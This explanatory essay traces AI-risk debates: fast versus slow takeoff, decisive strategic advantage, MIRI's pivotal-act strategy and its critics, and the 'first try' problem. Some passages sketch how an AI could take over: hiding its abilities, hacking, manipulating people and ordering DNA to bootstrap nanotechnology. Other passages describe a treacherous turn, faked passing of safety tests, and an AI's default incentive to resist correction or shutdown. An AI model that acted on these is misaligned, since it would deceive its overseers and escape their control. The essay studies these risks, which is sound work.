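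Neither man fully answered the other's best question. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if researchers thought faster, rather than there being more of them. Ten thousand researchers working for a year cannot do what a hundred could do in a century, though both add up to 10,000 years of work. Hanson replied that simple economic models count speed and numbers together as one quantity of labour, which ignores the difference. Hanson had asked for evidence of a rapid series of architectural insights, and Yudkowsky gave him little. He pointed to flaws in human thinking as proof that better designs exist. Hanson answered that people can spot a flaw in something without knowing how to build it, as he could tell that a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

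Near the end of their debate, Yudkowsky wrote that his argument would still hold if takeoff took two years rather than one week. Hanson pointed out that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years might be difficult but was "hardly unheard-of". In a takeoff that long, the leading project has to keep its progress secret, or at least keep others from copying its work or stopping it.

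The two men discussed the same themes in person in 2011 without settling them. In a 2014 post prompted by Bostrom's book, Hanson accepted that machines would eventually be better than people at nearly every mental task and that economic growth might speed up greatly. But he still could not believe that one machine, built with a tiny share of the world's resources, would go within weeks from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

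### A fast takeoff that everyone shares

Suppose ten equally good AI projects each find improvements every week that raise productivity by 3 percent. If they all copy one another's improvements, each project's productivity rises by about 34 percent a week (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34). After 26 weeks the ten projects are still level, and each is more than 2,000 times as productive as when it started.

Now suppose one project follows the UberTool plan. The result depends on whether it can still learn from the others.

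| What the tenth project does | Its productivity after 26 weeks | Productivity of each of the other nine |
|---|---|---|
| Shares its work and copies the others | About 2,200 times the start | About 2,200 times the start |
| Neither shares nor copies | About 2.2 times the start | About 1,000 times the start |
| Copies the others but keeps its own work secret | About 2,200 times the start | About 1,000 times the start |

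Hanson's objection to UberTool is that a project that cuts itself off completely falls hopelessly behind. Secrecy helps only if the others keep sharing, and even then the secretive project is only about twice as productive as its rivals. But the example leaves out the compounding that Yudkowsky cared about. If a more productive project also finds improvements faster, its lead will keep widening. How local the takeoff becomes depends on whether this compounding is stronger than the leaks.

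People could be in danger even if no project pulled ahead. Yudkowsky argued that a community of AIs might share improvements freely among themselves while human brains stayed as slow as ever. The AIs could then agree to exclude people. Hanson thought they would hesitate, because they would rely on the same legal institutions to keep peace with one another. By this stage, Yudkowsky was defending the claim that AIs as a group would outpace humans, which could be true even if no single AI outpaced the others.

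### How far ahead leaders have been

Bostrom approached locality through the history of technology races. In his fifth chapter he compared the dates at which different countries first acquired strategically important technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union were the first two in each of these cases:

| Technology | First country | Second country | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
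| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Under a month |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

All five leads were longer than a week. But a two-year takeoff, which Yudkowsky thought would be fast enough, would have outlasted the lead in three of the five races.

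The gaps depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a true two-stage hydrogen bomb until 1955, three years after the Americans. The first American in space made only a short suborbital flight, and no American orbited the Earth until nine months later.

These were also races between two rival governments that spent heavily and tried to keep secrets. In the 2008 debate, Shulman noted that the Manhattan Project had more trouble keeping its work from the Soviet Union than from Nazi Germany, because many nuclear scientists sympathised with communism. Companies that hire one another's staff and publish some of their research might have shorter leads. But a fission bomb could not help design the next one, so these dates cannot show whether a lead would grow once the technology started improving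 itself.

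## How did a fast local takeoff promise one project a decisive advantage?

A lead of a few months is worth little in a technology that improves slowly and a great deal in one that improves quickly. Suppose two AI projects follow the same path, one of them L months behind the other, and capability doubles every d months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

2^(L/d)

For a lead of six months, this gives:

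| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.5 | About 1.4 times |
| Month | 6 | 64 times |
| Week | 26 | About 67 million times |

In the first case, a follower with a bigger budget might make up the difference. In the last, no budget could.

The formula assumes that the doubling time stays constant, that the follower copies nothing, and that a single scale can measure capability. If doublings get faster, the leader's advantage grows. With the self-improving system whose intelligence would become infinite after 12 months, a project with a one-month lead is only 1.09 times as capable as its rival after its first month, but twice as capable after 11 months and three times as capable two weeks later. Bostrom compared this to two cyclists on a steep hill, who move further apart when the first one reaches the top and speeds down the other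 side.

If a follower can copy whatever the leader was doing a month ago, the lead is effectively one month, and with monthly doublings the leader's advantage falls from 64 times to 2. Bostrom accepted that imitation usually holds leaders back, but thought it might get harder as the gap grew. A follower may not understand the leader's latest methods, or may lack the systems needed to run them. An AI also has no disgruntled employees for rivals to hire or bribe.

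He thought secret mathematics might be a closer precedent than bombs or rockets, because it needs no new factories. British government cryptographers knew two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography by the early 1970s and kept them secret for years, but academics found the same ideas independently and published them in 1976 and 1978.

The third assumption is the most ambiguous, because an AI project with 64 times its rival's capability could have very different amounts of power. It might have 64 times as many competent research assistants, or it might have a system that can do things no number of assistants could.

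### From capability to control

By a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom meant a lead, in technology and in other respects, that was big enough for "complete world domination". No particular multiple of a rival's capability guarantees this, so he looked at what a superintelligence could do with its abilities. He listed six kinds of task and said that a system that sufficiently excelled at one of them had the corresponding "superpower":

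- improving its own intelligence or that of other systems
- planning towards distant goals against intelligent opposition
- persuading and manipulating people
- breaking into computer systems
- inventing new technology, including weapons and surveillance
- doing profitable intellectual work

Bostrom thought an AI that was good enough at improving its own intelligence could use that skill to acquire others, such as hacking and persuasion. It could then take over computers, steal money, win human allies, and earn money through ordinary business to buy whatever it could not take. In the takeover he sketched, the AI hides its growing abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

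Bostrom took from Yudkowsky one route by which an AI could develop advanced nanotechnology. The AI works out which DNA sequences will produce proteins that fold into useful shapes. It emails these sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then pays or tricks someone into mixing the vials that arrive. The proteins form a crude molecular machine, which builds better machines, and so on. Bostrom concluded that a superintelligence's power "resides in its brain, not its hands", since a single human accomplice might be enough to start the process.

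Bostrom thought that a project that controlled the first superintelligence would probably have a decisive advantage. But he warned that the AI, which acts for itself in this scenario, would hold power more directly than the project would. Winning the race would help the project's members only if their AI did what they wanted.

### Would the winner use its advantage?

Bostrom expected that the holder of such an advantage might form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation. It could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or a machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise goes unnoticed. A singleton can solve problems that rival powers cannot, such as arms races.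 But if it goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it, and no healthier societies remain to compete with it or take in its refugees.

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 suggests that a leader might hold back from using its advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell and von Neumann both advocated launching or threatening a first strike to preserve the monopoly. The American government instead proposed the Baruch plan in 1946, which would have given an international agency control of nuclear technology. Stalin rejected the plan because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have been outvoted, and the monopoly ended without either side forming a singleton.

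Bostrom gave several reasons why people in this position hesitate. They dislike risking everything, they cannot foresee the result, and some actions seem wrong to them whatever the benefits. They also have to worry about each other, because if sixty members of a group of a hundred can seize power and exclude the rest, thirty-five of those sixty can then exclude the other twenty-five. Finally, conquest by nuclear war would have caused appalling harm.

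He argued that few of these reasons need apply to an AI, which might be a single agent with no colleagues to fear and no aversion to risk. Better technology would also reduce the effort and harm involved. A country that could disarm every other country at the press of a button, without killing anyone, would be much more tempted than the United States was in 1947. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a later essay on Astral Codex Ten, similarly suggests that a leader might use superintelligence for a bloodless regime change.

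This reply is more convincing for an AI that acts on its own than for people who control one. The directors of a company with an obedient superintelligence would have easier options than President Truman had, but they could still distrust one another or think a takeover wrong.

### Could a lead really bring dominance?

*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a post for the group reading Bostrom's book, included a dissent by Christiano. He pointed out that new technologies usually spread. A small group with a better technology tends to sell or lease it, because it is worth more when more people use it. The group will also do further research more slowly than the rest of the world combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which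 he thought was conceivable but unlikely.

A 10,000-fold increase takes about 13 doublings. If productivity grows in step with capability, the team would need a lead of 13 years when capability doubles yearly, 13 months when it doubles monthly, and three months when it doubles weekly. Much of the disagreement was therefore about how fast capability would grow. Christiano agreed that very fast changes in capability would lead to a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world.

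A commenter on the post objected that a project would not have to outproduce the world. It might only need to outmatch a well-chosen part of it, such as all the armies of the northern hemisphere, or steal what others made. Christiano replied that AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, and that governments were more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to get away with stealing theirs. He conceded that a sophisticated AI might do well in an all-out conflict with the completely unprepared world of 2014, but said he would be surprised if people were still unprepared when human-level AI looked close.

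Another obstacle is that weapons and factories take time to build, however clever their designer. Cotra thinks a country would probably gain a decisive advantage if a six-month lead in AI became a lead of centuries in weapons technology. That would require AI to speed up progress in physical technology several hundred times. With only a tenfold speedup, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old rate. The United States was five years ahead of the Soviet Union in multiple-warhead missiles, but that lead did not allow it to dominate the Soviets.

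Bostrom's answer to this was self-replicating nanotechnology, because it can start in a beaker without supporting industry. Like the mail-order story, this answer works only if such machines are possible and the AI can get them right without a long series of failed experiments.

Existing weapons are harder to overcome than a gap in technology suggests. A state with nuclear missiles does not have to match the leader's technology as long as it can still retaliate. The leader would have to destroy or disable nearly all of those missiles, or persuade their owners not to fire. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the military advantage from superintelligence to that from nuclear weapons and said it would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites that claim when describing this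 school of thought. Whether he is right depends on specific abilities, such as finding submarines, that a general measure of capability cannot establish.

Members of the reading group looked for historical examples. One suggested Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others answered that epidemics and large numbers of local allies had helped the Spaniards. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became a prominent AI forecaster, replied that an AI could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a human war. Another commenter doubted that even the American nuclear monopoly had been decisive, since the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

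Rivals might also act before the leader's advantage became decisive. Bostrom feared that a lagging state would launch a desperate strike, and that the leader, expecting this, would strike first. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the same danger between the United States and China, where the country falling behind might use force while it still could. Rivals can act only if they notice in time, which is more likely in the two-year takeoff that Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed than in one lasting a week. Kokotajlo later argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) that a slower takeoff could also give one side a decisive advantage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) leaves the question open. It warns that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but adds that the spread of technology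 could help preserve checks on power.

### What people concluded about strategy

If one project would end up in control, it mattered a great deal which one. Bostrom distinguished the people who build a system from those who decide how it will be used. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but it answered to a government whose electorate was about a tenth of the world's adults. He expected governments to take over any project on their territory that seemed close to a takeoff, if they noticed it. Private individuals would have the most influence if governments did not notice, so he suggested that activists might plan mainly for that case even if they thought it less likely. This was a sensible way to have an effect, but it meant that plans could centre on small, unsupervised teams without anyone having shown that such teams would probably win.

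A second conclusion was that racing makes teams less cautious. In a model Bostrom described, each team chooses how much effort to put into safety, and that effort slows it down. Suppose two equally able teams each take precautions that give their AI a 90 percent chance of being safe. Each wins half the time, so each has a 45 percent chance of winning with a safe AI. If one team cuts its safety level to 89 percent, it becomes slightly faster and is certain to win, so its chance of winning with a safe AI rises to 89 percent. The other team then has the same reason to cut further, and this continues until neither takes any precautions.

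If each team would be just as happy to see the other succeed, neither has a reason to cut corners, because doing so lowers the chance that somebody wins with a safe AI from 90 percent to 89 percent. Bostrom therefore wanted competitors to have a stake in one another's success, for instance by investing in each other or merging. In his model, risk also rises with the number of teams and falls when differences in ability matter more than skimping on safety.

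The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage doubted that this captured real competition. In comments that appear in *Superintelligence 28*, he suggested that firms might invest in safety because customers reward it, or because safety and capability sometimes improve together. He also noted that many of Bostrom's proposals assumed AI would be easy to improve. A secret international project makes less sense if building AI is long, incremental work.

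Bostrom thought it was too early for a formal global project, so he proposed a norm that people could adopt at once. His common good principle holds that anyone who builds a superintelligence should do it for everyone's benefit, guided by ethical ideals that most people share. A company could apply it by promising to share out all profits above a very high limit, such as a trillion dollars a year. The promise would cost almost nothing when made, because hardly any company expected to reach the limit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a similar argument for agreeing on the principle before anyone knew who would win and had a selfish reason to reject it. A winner with a decisive advantage might not keep such a promise, since nobody could force it to.

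In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. It said it would "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

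This clause fits a race that one project is about to win, though it could also apply if takeoff lasted longer than days or weeks. It requires OpenAI to recognise which project is ahead and to trust that project's values, and the Charter left both judgements to OpenAI. The company still cited the commitment in a later statement of its plans, *Planning for AGI and beyond*. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles*, reported that a new statement of principles in April 2026 did not mention stepping aside for another project.

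Openness was more divisive. Musk argued when OpenAI was founded that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible, so that no small group could monopolise it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom agreed that openness made a monopoly less likely, but he thought it would also narrow the gap between the leading projects. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

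Bostrom worried that making a system safe might use up a project's lead. If a finished system needs six more months of safety work, a project with a shorter lead would be overtaken while doing it. A safe design might also run a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If running speed counts directly as capability, that slowdown equals about 6.6 doublings. To offset it, a project would need a lead of 6.6 years if capability doubles yearly, but less than seven weeks if it doubles weekly. A fast takeoff would therefore let a project with a short lead use an inefficient but safe design and stay ahead, though only temporarily. Bostrom suggested that the project could use this time to secure enough global coordination, for instance by forming a singleton, to stop anyone from launching a faster, more dangerous system.

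## How did that expectation lead to the idea of a pivotal act?

Bostrom had suggested that a project with a short lead could use it to secure global coordination, but he said little about how. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI gave a more specific answer, the pivotal act, in which the leading project uses its AI once to remove the danger from everyone else's. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. One careful project builds AGI first and is briefly ahead of the rest.
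2. Other projects will soon follow, and sooner or later one of them will build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
3. The leading project does not have time to solve alignment fully, so it cannot build an AI that it would trust to run the long-term future.
4. It should therefore build the most limited AI that is still able to end the danger.
5. It should use that AI for this one purpose and then stop.
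6. Humanity can then take its time over the remaining questions, including what kind of future it wants.

The second step is that building a safe AI is not enough. Suppose nine projects follow the leader, and each has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Even if the leader's system is perfectly safe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 87 percent (1 − 0.8^9). *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, a later version of this reasoning, also starts by arguing that if AGI that can do science and engineering spreads widely, everyone dies, so the obvious use for the first such system is to stop the others.

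### What counts as pivotal

Arbital was an online encyclopedia for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI. Its article *Pivotal act* defines pivotal acts as "actions that will make a large positive difference a billion years later". It calls this a guarded term, one that people should take care not to stretch, because someone who learns that a favourite project matters less than they had hoped will be tempted to argue that it is still indirectly relevant.

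One of its examples is an AI so tightly confined that it can only confirm that preselected theorems have proofs. This might help mathematics, which might help alignment research, but nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would make the world safe. Curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis don't count as pivotal acts either, because neither would solve the alignment problem.

Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, with red aces good and black ones disastrous. The dealing continues until an ace appears or something stops it. A card that raised the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 percent would be very welcome but not pivotal.

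Until November 2021 the definition also covered catastrophes, so an unaligned AI taking over the universe counted as a pivotal event. This made it awkward to ask for the easiest pivotal act, because ways to destroy the world are much easier to find than the good outcomes the question was meant to elicit. With Yudkowsky's agreement, an editor changed the page so that "pivotal" referred only to good events that secure a win or make one far more likely.

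According to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a 2022 LessWrong post, the Arbital entry dates from 2015, but the term caught on only after MIRI published a series of conversations about AI risk in 2021. By 2022 people were already stretching it to cover anything that delayed AGI by a few years.

### An AI with one job

Bostrom distinguished a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own, from a genie, which carries out an order and waits for the next one. MIRI started out with the more ambitious kind, a sovereign, in mind. Yudkowsky had long hoped for one that would do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) reported that by March 2016 MIRI had become more interested in genies, which he called task-directed AGI.

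Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they mean before and during a task. It needs only enough power for that task, so its builders can try to limit its abilities. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing the patients is hard, but probably easier than describing everything that people value. The entry suggests that this might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". The drawback is that the people who control a genie may be tempted to keep finding new uses for it.

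Christiano doubted that the change would add much safety. In the comments on the entry, he compared a genie with an AI that predicts what its users would tell it to do and acts on the prediction. He argued that the genie would have to consult people about every medium-term or long-term decision, which would soon become impractical, especially if those people needed advice from other AIs that also had to consult people. Yudkowsky replied that predicting human wishes was the harder problem. He thought getting an AI to make a burrito with few side effects might be much easier than getting it to predict what people would think about the effects of AI burrito-making on society.

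Christiano's objection is strongest if the genie has to compete with less restricted AIs for years. The genie's restrictions are less of a handicap for a project that needs its AI for one job and is well ahead of its rivals.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, argued that the project should choose whichever sufficient plan requires the least dangerous thinking by the first AGI. This may not be the plan that looks mildest from outside. For example, he considered it more dangerous for an AI to search for strategies across every field of knowledge at once than to search within one field. He argued that the broader searches should be rare and should require the operators' approval.

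In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, asked Yudkowsky about using an AI to make faster progress on alignment. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. He thought it would be safer to use an AI for engineering, even if the result was a more drastic intervention in the world. His usual example of a pivotal act was disabling all the world's advanced chips. He used it as a placeholder to indicate how much power was needed, and said he did not plan to do it.

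### From MIRI's 2017 plan to *AGI Ruin*

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) set out the whole strategy by working backwards from a good long-term future. To reach one, humanity would need a stable period to work out what it wanted. Before that, someone would have to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI might cause an existential catastrophe. MIRI expected that ending it would require new technology, which an AGI could develop by automating a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks. MIRI proposed that developers build a "minimal aligned AGI" with the fewest capabilities needed for those tasks.

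The project would need a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. It would also need tight security, trustworthy leadership and a detailed understanding of what each part of its system was doing. MIRI believed that no existing project met all these conditions. It did not insist on a small team, and thought AGI might come from anything from a Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration.

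Some readers thought this meant that MIRI planned to build AGI. *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explains that the list described the most likely route to a good outcome, whoever took it. Other readers took "minimal aligned" to mean "minimally aligned", and thought developers could do a little safety work and then deploy. MIRI wanted developers to make the system as safe as they could and also limit its capabilities.

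In the 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a very few actors had AGI. Someone would have to perform the pivotal act during that time.

Yudkowsky was gloomier in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, which warned that developers would have to succeed on the first critical try. People had hoped to find a "weak" pivotal act, something an AI could do while still too weak to be dangerous that would stop every other project. He argued that no such act exists, because preventing anyone anywhere from building AGI takes a lot of power, and an AI with that much power is no longer too weak to be dangerous. If a task needed so little power, people could do it already. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, quoted this passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* and agreed with it, but he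 drew the opposite lesson, that no single actor should attempt a pivotal act.

The strategy would give a few developers enormous power, and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, tried to say how they should use it. He thought a competent international collaboration should ideally manage the arrival of AGI, but since none existed, the job would fall to whoever was in a position to do it. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) advised these developers to end the danger first, then leave lasting decisions about the future to a process that allows for moral progress. He noted that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had been able to fix their morals permanently.

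Soares gave similar advice to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in *Comments on OpenAI’s “Planning for AGI and beyond”*. He expected early AGI to be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, so he likened giving everyone access to putting "a nuclear bomb in every household". He thought access could widen once the acute risk period was over. He accepted that people might build defensive technology in secret to buy time, ideally under a government, but opposed letting a small group control the world.

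This plan would not force the developers to give up their power afterwards. Soares hoped that anyone competent enough to solve alignment would probably also be sane enough to give it up. That may be true of the researchers he knew, but the people who solve alignment may not be the ones in charge.

### Critch's objection

In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (April 2022), Critch argued that AI developers should not plan to shut down their rivals by force. He accepted that AGI could cause human extinction and that someone would probably build an unsafe one if the world allowed it. But he thought such a plan would do harm long before anyone carried it out. A company with such a plan has to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world, and those people may come to distrust outsiders and then one another. When some of them leave, rivals will hear about the plan, fear for their own safety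 and race harder. Critch was relieved that the leading AI companies did not seem to believe that developers should make such plans.

Critch also thought the reasoning overlooked the possibility of outside help. A company on its way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, and it can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help regulate the technology. He was happy for humanity to have some way of disabling out-of-control AI in an emergency, as long as AI companies were not the ones preparing it.

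In June Critch named the alternative a pivotal process, in which many institutions together bring about the change that a pivotal act would impose. His example was an "AI immune system", a much more secure internet with devices that could shut down any hardware running a rogue AI. Building it would be a pivotal process if several states and companies each built a part in their own territory, rather than one institution imposing all of it. Critch did not predict that they would succeed, but he thought trying this would be safer than attempting a pivotal act because the change could happen in pieces.

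Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounded mild only because it was vague. He asked who would run the system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. He said he had chosen a frightening example of his own to be frank about what stopping AGI would involve. His questions were fair, but nobody could ask them about the act he preferred, because he had told Ngo that he had one in mind without saying what it was.

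Other critics of Critch doubted that outsiders would help. One commenter wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts picture a world where most organisations are not worried about AI, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another wondered whether a safe leader could protect people without shutting anyone down, for example by deploying vaccines against new viruses and deterring attacks, but later conceded that a careful project might fall behind less cautious ones while doing this.

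A commenter on Soares's post wanted states to reach an agreement before anyone deployed AGI, and gave examples of how long earlier treaties had taken. Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in August 1968 and countries signed it in 1972, while the New START nuclear treaty took about two years. Rob Bensinger, who had helped Soares edit the post, thought most hopes for regulation assumed more like fifty years of experience with human-level AI. He expected one year, or perhaps five, because in Go less than a year had passed between the last time AI could not beat any professional and the last time a human could beat the best AI.

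The treaties are encouraging if the takeoff lasts five years, but less encouraging than they seem. The biological weapons treaty had no system for checking compliance, and the thinking behind the 1972 nuclear agreement went back to about 1960. In a one-year takeoff, states would need an agreement nearly ready before it began.

### Would a pivotal act work?

Some critics argued that even shutting down every rival project might gain little time. The group in charge could come under pressure and launch a more ambitious AI soon afterwards, before anyone had worked out what goals to give it. Defenders could answer that a short time may be enough. In one of Arbital's examples, a limited AI makes computer copies of fifty researchers and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed. Each copy would do about 27 years of thinking in a day. The copies might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be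 working much faster than everyone else. A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* argued that a delay of six years is enough if there is a second plan that needs six years, and that without a second plan the delay is not a pivotal act.

The researchers in that example depend on technology that nobody has. Critics on LessWrong objected that an AI able to do so much neuroscience would already be very general, and so no longer safely limited. They said they had never seen a workable example of a pivotal act. Rivals can rebuild whatever they lose, so the leading project would have to keep stopping them indefinitely, which would make it something like a world government. New machines also need factories and supply chains, and a state might seize the project while it was building them. MIRI staff had found some of these subjects too sensitive to publish freely, so outsiders cannot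 tell a good secret plan from no plan. MIRI has since turned to other means and now calls for international coordination to stop the race (MIRI, 2025).

The idea also drew criticism for steering people towards heroic deeds. One commenter pointed out that engineers make a nuclear power station safe mainly through many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading. Armed men could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room and shutting down the reactor, but nobody would design a safety system around that. AI developers might also have ordinary commercial reasons to make their systems more reliable.

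A defender answered that no one can tell from a general rule about complex systems whether AGI is an exception, and that people who trust the rule too much will die if it is. This is true, but it does not show that AGI is an exception. In the card example, thirty small measures that each added one percentage point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50 to 80 percent, though none would be pivotal. The disagreement is about whether thirty such measures exist and whether people would have time to carry them out.

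### Which steps need a fast local takeoff?

The six steps depend on the takeoff to very different degrees.

| Step | What it needs |
|---|---|
| 1. A careful project is ahead | A temporary lead, longer than the safety work and the act together |
| 2. Others will build unsafe AGI | No particular speed, as long as the technology spreads |
| 3. There is no time to solve alignment fully | A short deadline, which could come from close rivals or from a fast takeoff |
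| 4. The AI should be as limited as possible | No particular speed, as long as extra capability adds danger |
| 5. The project acts alone | A leader far stronger than anyone who might resist, and institutions too slow to help |
| 6. Humanity settles the rest slowly | A lasting end to the danger, however the takeoff went |

Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and needs six months for safety work and three for the pivotal act. It has enough time whether capability doubles every month or every year. But with monthly doublings it is 4,096 times as capable as its nearest rival, and with yearly doublings only twice as capable. A project with a twofold advantage could hardly force every other company and government to stop. It would need allies, and might have time to find them.

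*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* raises the possibility that a few holders of AGI with similar values could perform a pivotal act together, without a single leader. In a slower or more widely shared takeoff, someone would still have to prevent unsafe AGI, but doing so would look much more like the diplomacy Critch wanted.

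## Why was alignment treated as something to get right on the first try?

A pivotal act requires an AI strong enough to stop every rival project, and nobody can safely rehearse such an act. Any superintelligence raised the same worry, whatever its intended use.

Engineers usually build something, find out what goes wrong and change the next design. Early writers on AI risk thought this approach would fail for superintelligence, for two reasons. An overwhelmingly powerful AI could prevent people from switching it off or changing its goals, so a mistake would be permanent. And tests on a weaker AI might not show how it would behave once it was powerful. The argument needs both parts, because people could live with imperfect tests if they could still correct a superintelligence, and they could find the mistakes beforehand if the tests were reliable.

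A fast takeoff makes both problems worse. Suppose an AI is a mediocre programmer on Monday and can defeat every government on Friday. Its developers would have perhaps two days in which a failure would be both informative and survivable, so they could not run an experiment that takes a month.

### The treacherous turn

In the eighth chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave the best-known reason to distrust tests. He described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. Its goals can stay the same throughout. Its developers would shut it down or retrain it if they knew that its goals conflicted with theirs, so even an AI with bad goals does best by behaving well for as long as it can be stopped.

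Suppose developers think an AI is equally likely to have good or bad goals. An AI with good goals passes their safety test 99 percent of the time. If an AI with bad goals can't pretend to have good ones, and passes only 10 percent of the time, then a pass raises the developers' confidence that the AI's goals are good from 50 to 91 percent. If an AI with bad goals can pretend well enough to pass 99 percent of the time, their confidence stays at 50 percent after a pass, even if they repeat the test.

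Bostrom imagined a society learning the wrong lesson from its experience with early AI. Early driverless vehicles cause accidents, smarter ones cause fewer, and after years of such data people conclude that smarter AI is safer. The trend is real, but it comes from systems too limited to plan around their makers.

Deception isn't always necessary. In another of his examples, an AI has the goal of making its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful and pleasant, so it behaves that way. Later it realises that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. A perfect lie detector would have found nothing wrong before then, because the AI had not yet thought of the plan.

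By 2021 Yudkowsky had come to think it more likely than not that an AI would plot openly for a while before realising that it should hide its plans, which could serve as a warning. But he expected that when the open plotting stopped, its operators would believe their latest round of training had fixed the problem.

### What MIRI chose to study

MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, published on 23 December 2014, announced a research plan that started from this worry. In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) set out the plan. They wanted a theory that explained why anyone should expect an AI that seemed to work to keep working, and they chose six topics that they thought would help.

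Some early alignment researchers expected people to design only the first generally intelligent system, which would then build a superintelligence or turn itself into one. This system would have to judge successors smarter than itself. It could not predict everything they would do, because then they would not be smarter. Soares and Fallenstein called this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. A sufficiently powerful formal system also cannot prove its own consistency, so an AI that relied on proofs could not fully verify a successor that reasoned the same way. Even small doubts matter if people can't step in later. If each redesign has a 99 percent chance of preserving the AI's goals, they have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a hundred redesigns.

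Decision theory was on the list because an AI that compares its options has to work out what would happen if it took actions that it won't take. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players can each cooperate or betray the other. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An AI playing against an exact copy of itself can be sure that the copy will choose as it does. If it used standard causal reasoning, it would ignore this link and betray the copy. Soares and Fallenstein thought people might be able to build a superintelligence with such flawed reasoning, and that it could then make bad decisions even with the right goals, at a point when nobody could overrule it.

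Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. Soares and Fallenstein described a box containing an elaborate machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone can know exactly how the machine is built without knowing which chute the ball will fall into. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty because it assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of its beliefs. Almost everything a superintelligence concluded about its own plans would involve such guesses, and its builders would have to trust them in situations they had never tested.

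Another topic was how an AI should model a world that contains the AI itself. This is hard partly because the AI's picture of the world may change. Programmers might ask for diamond and define it as an arrangement of atoms, and the AI might then find that physics works differently than they thought. It would need to work out what counts as diamond under the new theory. If it made this discovery after becoming more capable than its programmers, they could not fix a bad translation of their definition.

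A corrigible AI accepts correction from its makers. By default, an AI has a reason to resist correction, because if its goals were changed it would no longer pursue its current ones. Soares and Fallenstein doubted that penalties for deception would help, since a clever AI could mislead people in ways its programmers had not defined as deception. They worked on a toy version of the problem, in which an AI should shut down when someone presses a button but have no reason to press the button or to stop others from pressing it. The best proposal was only a partial solution. Solving the problem would have undermined the argument that alignment had to work on the first try, because a superintelligence that accepted correction would give its makers a second try.

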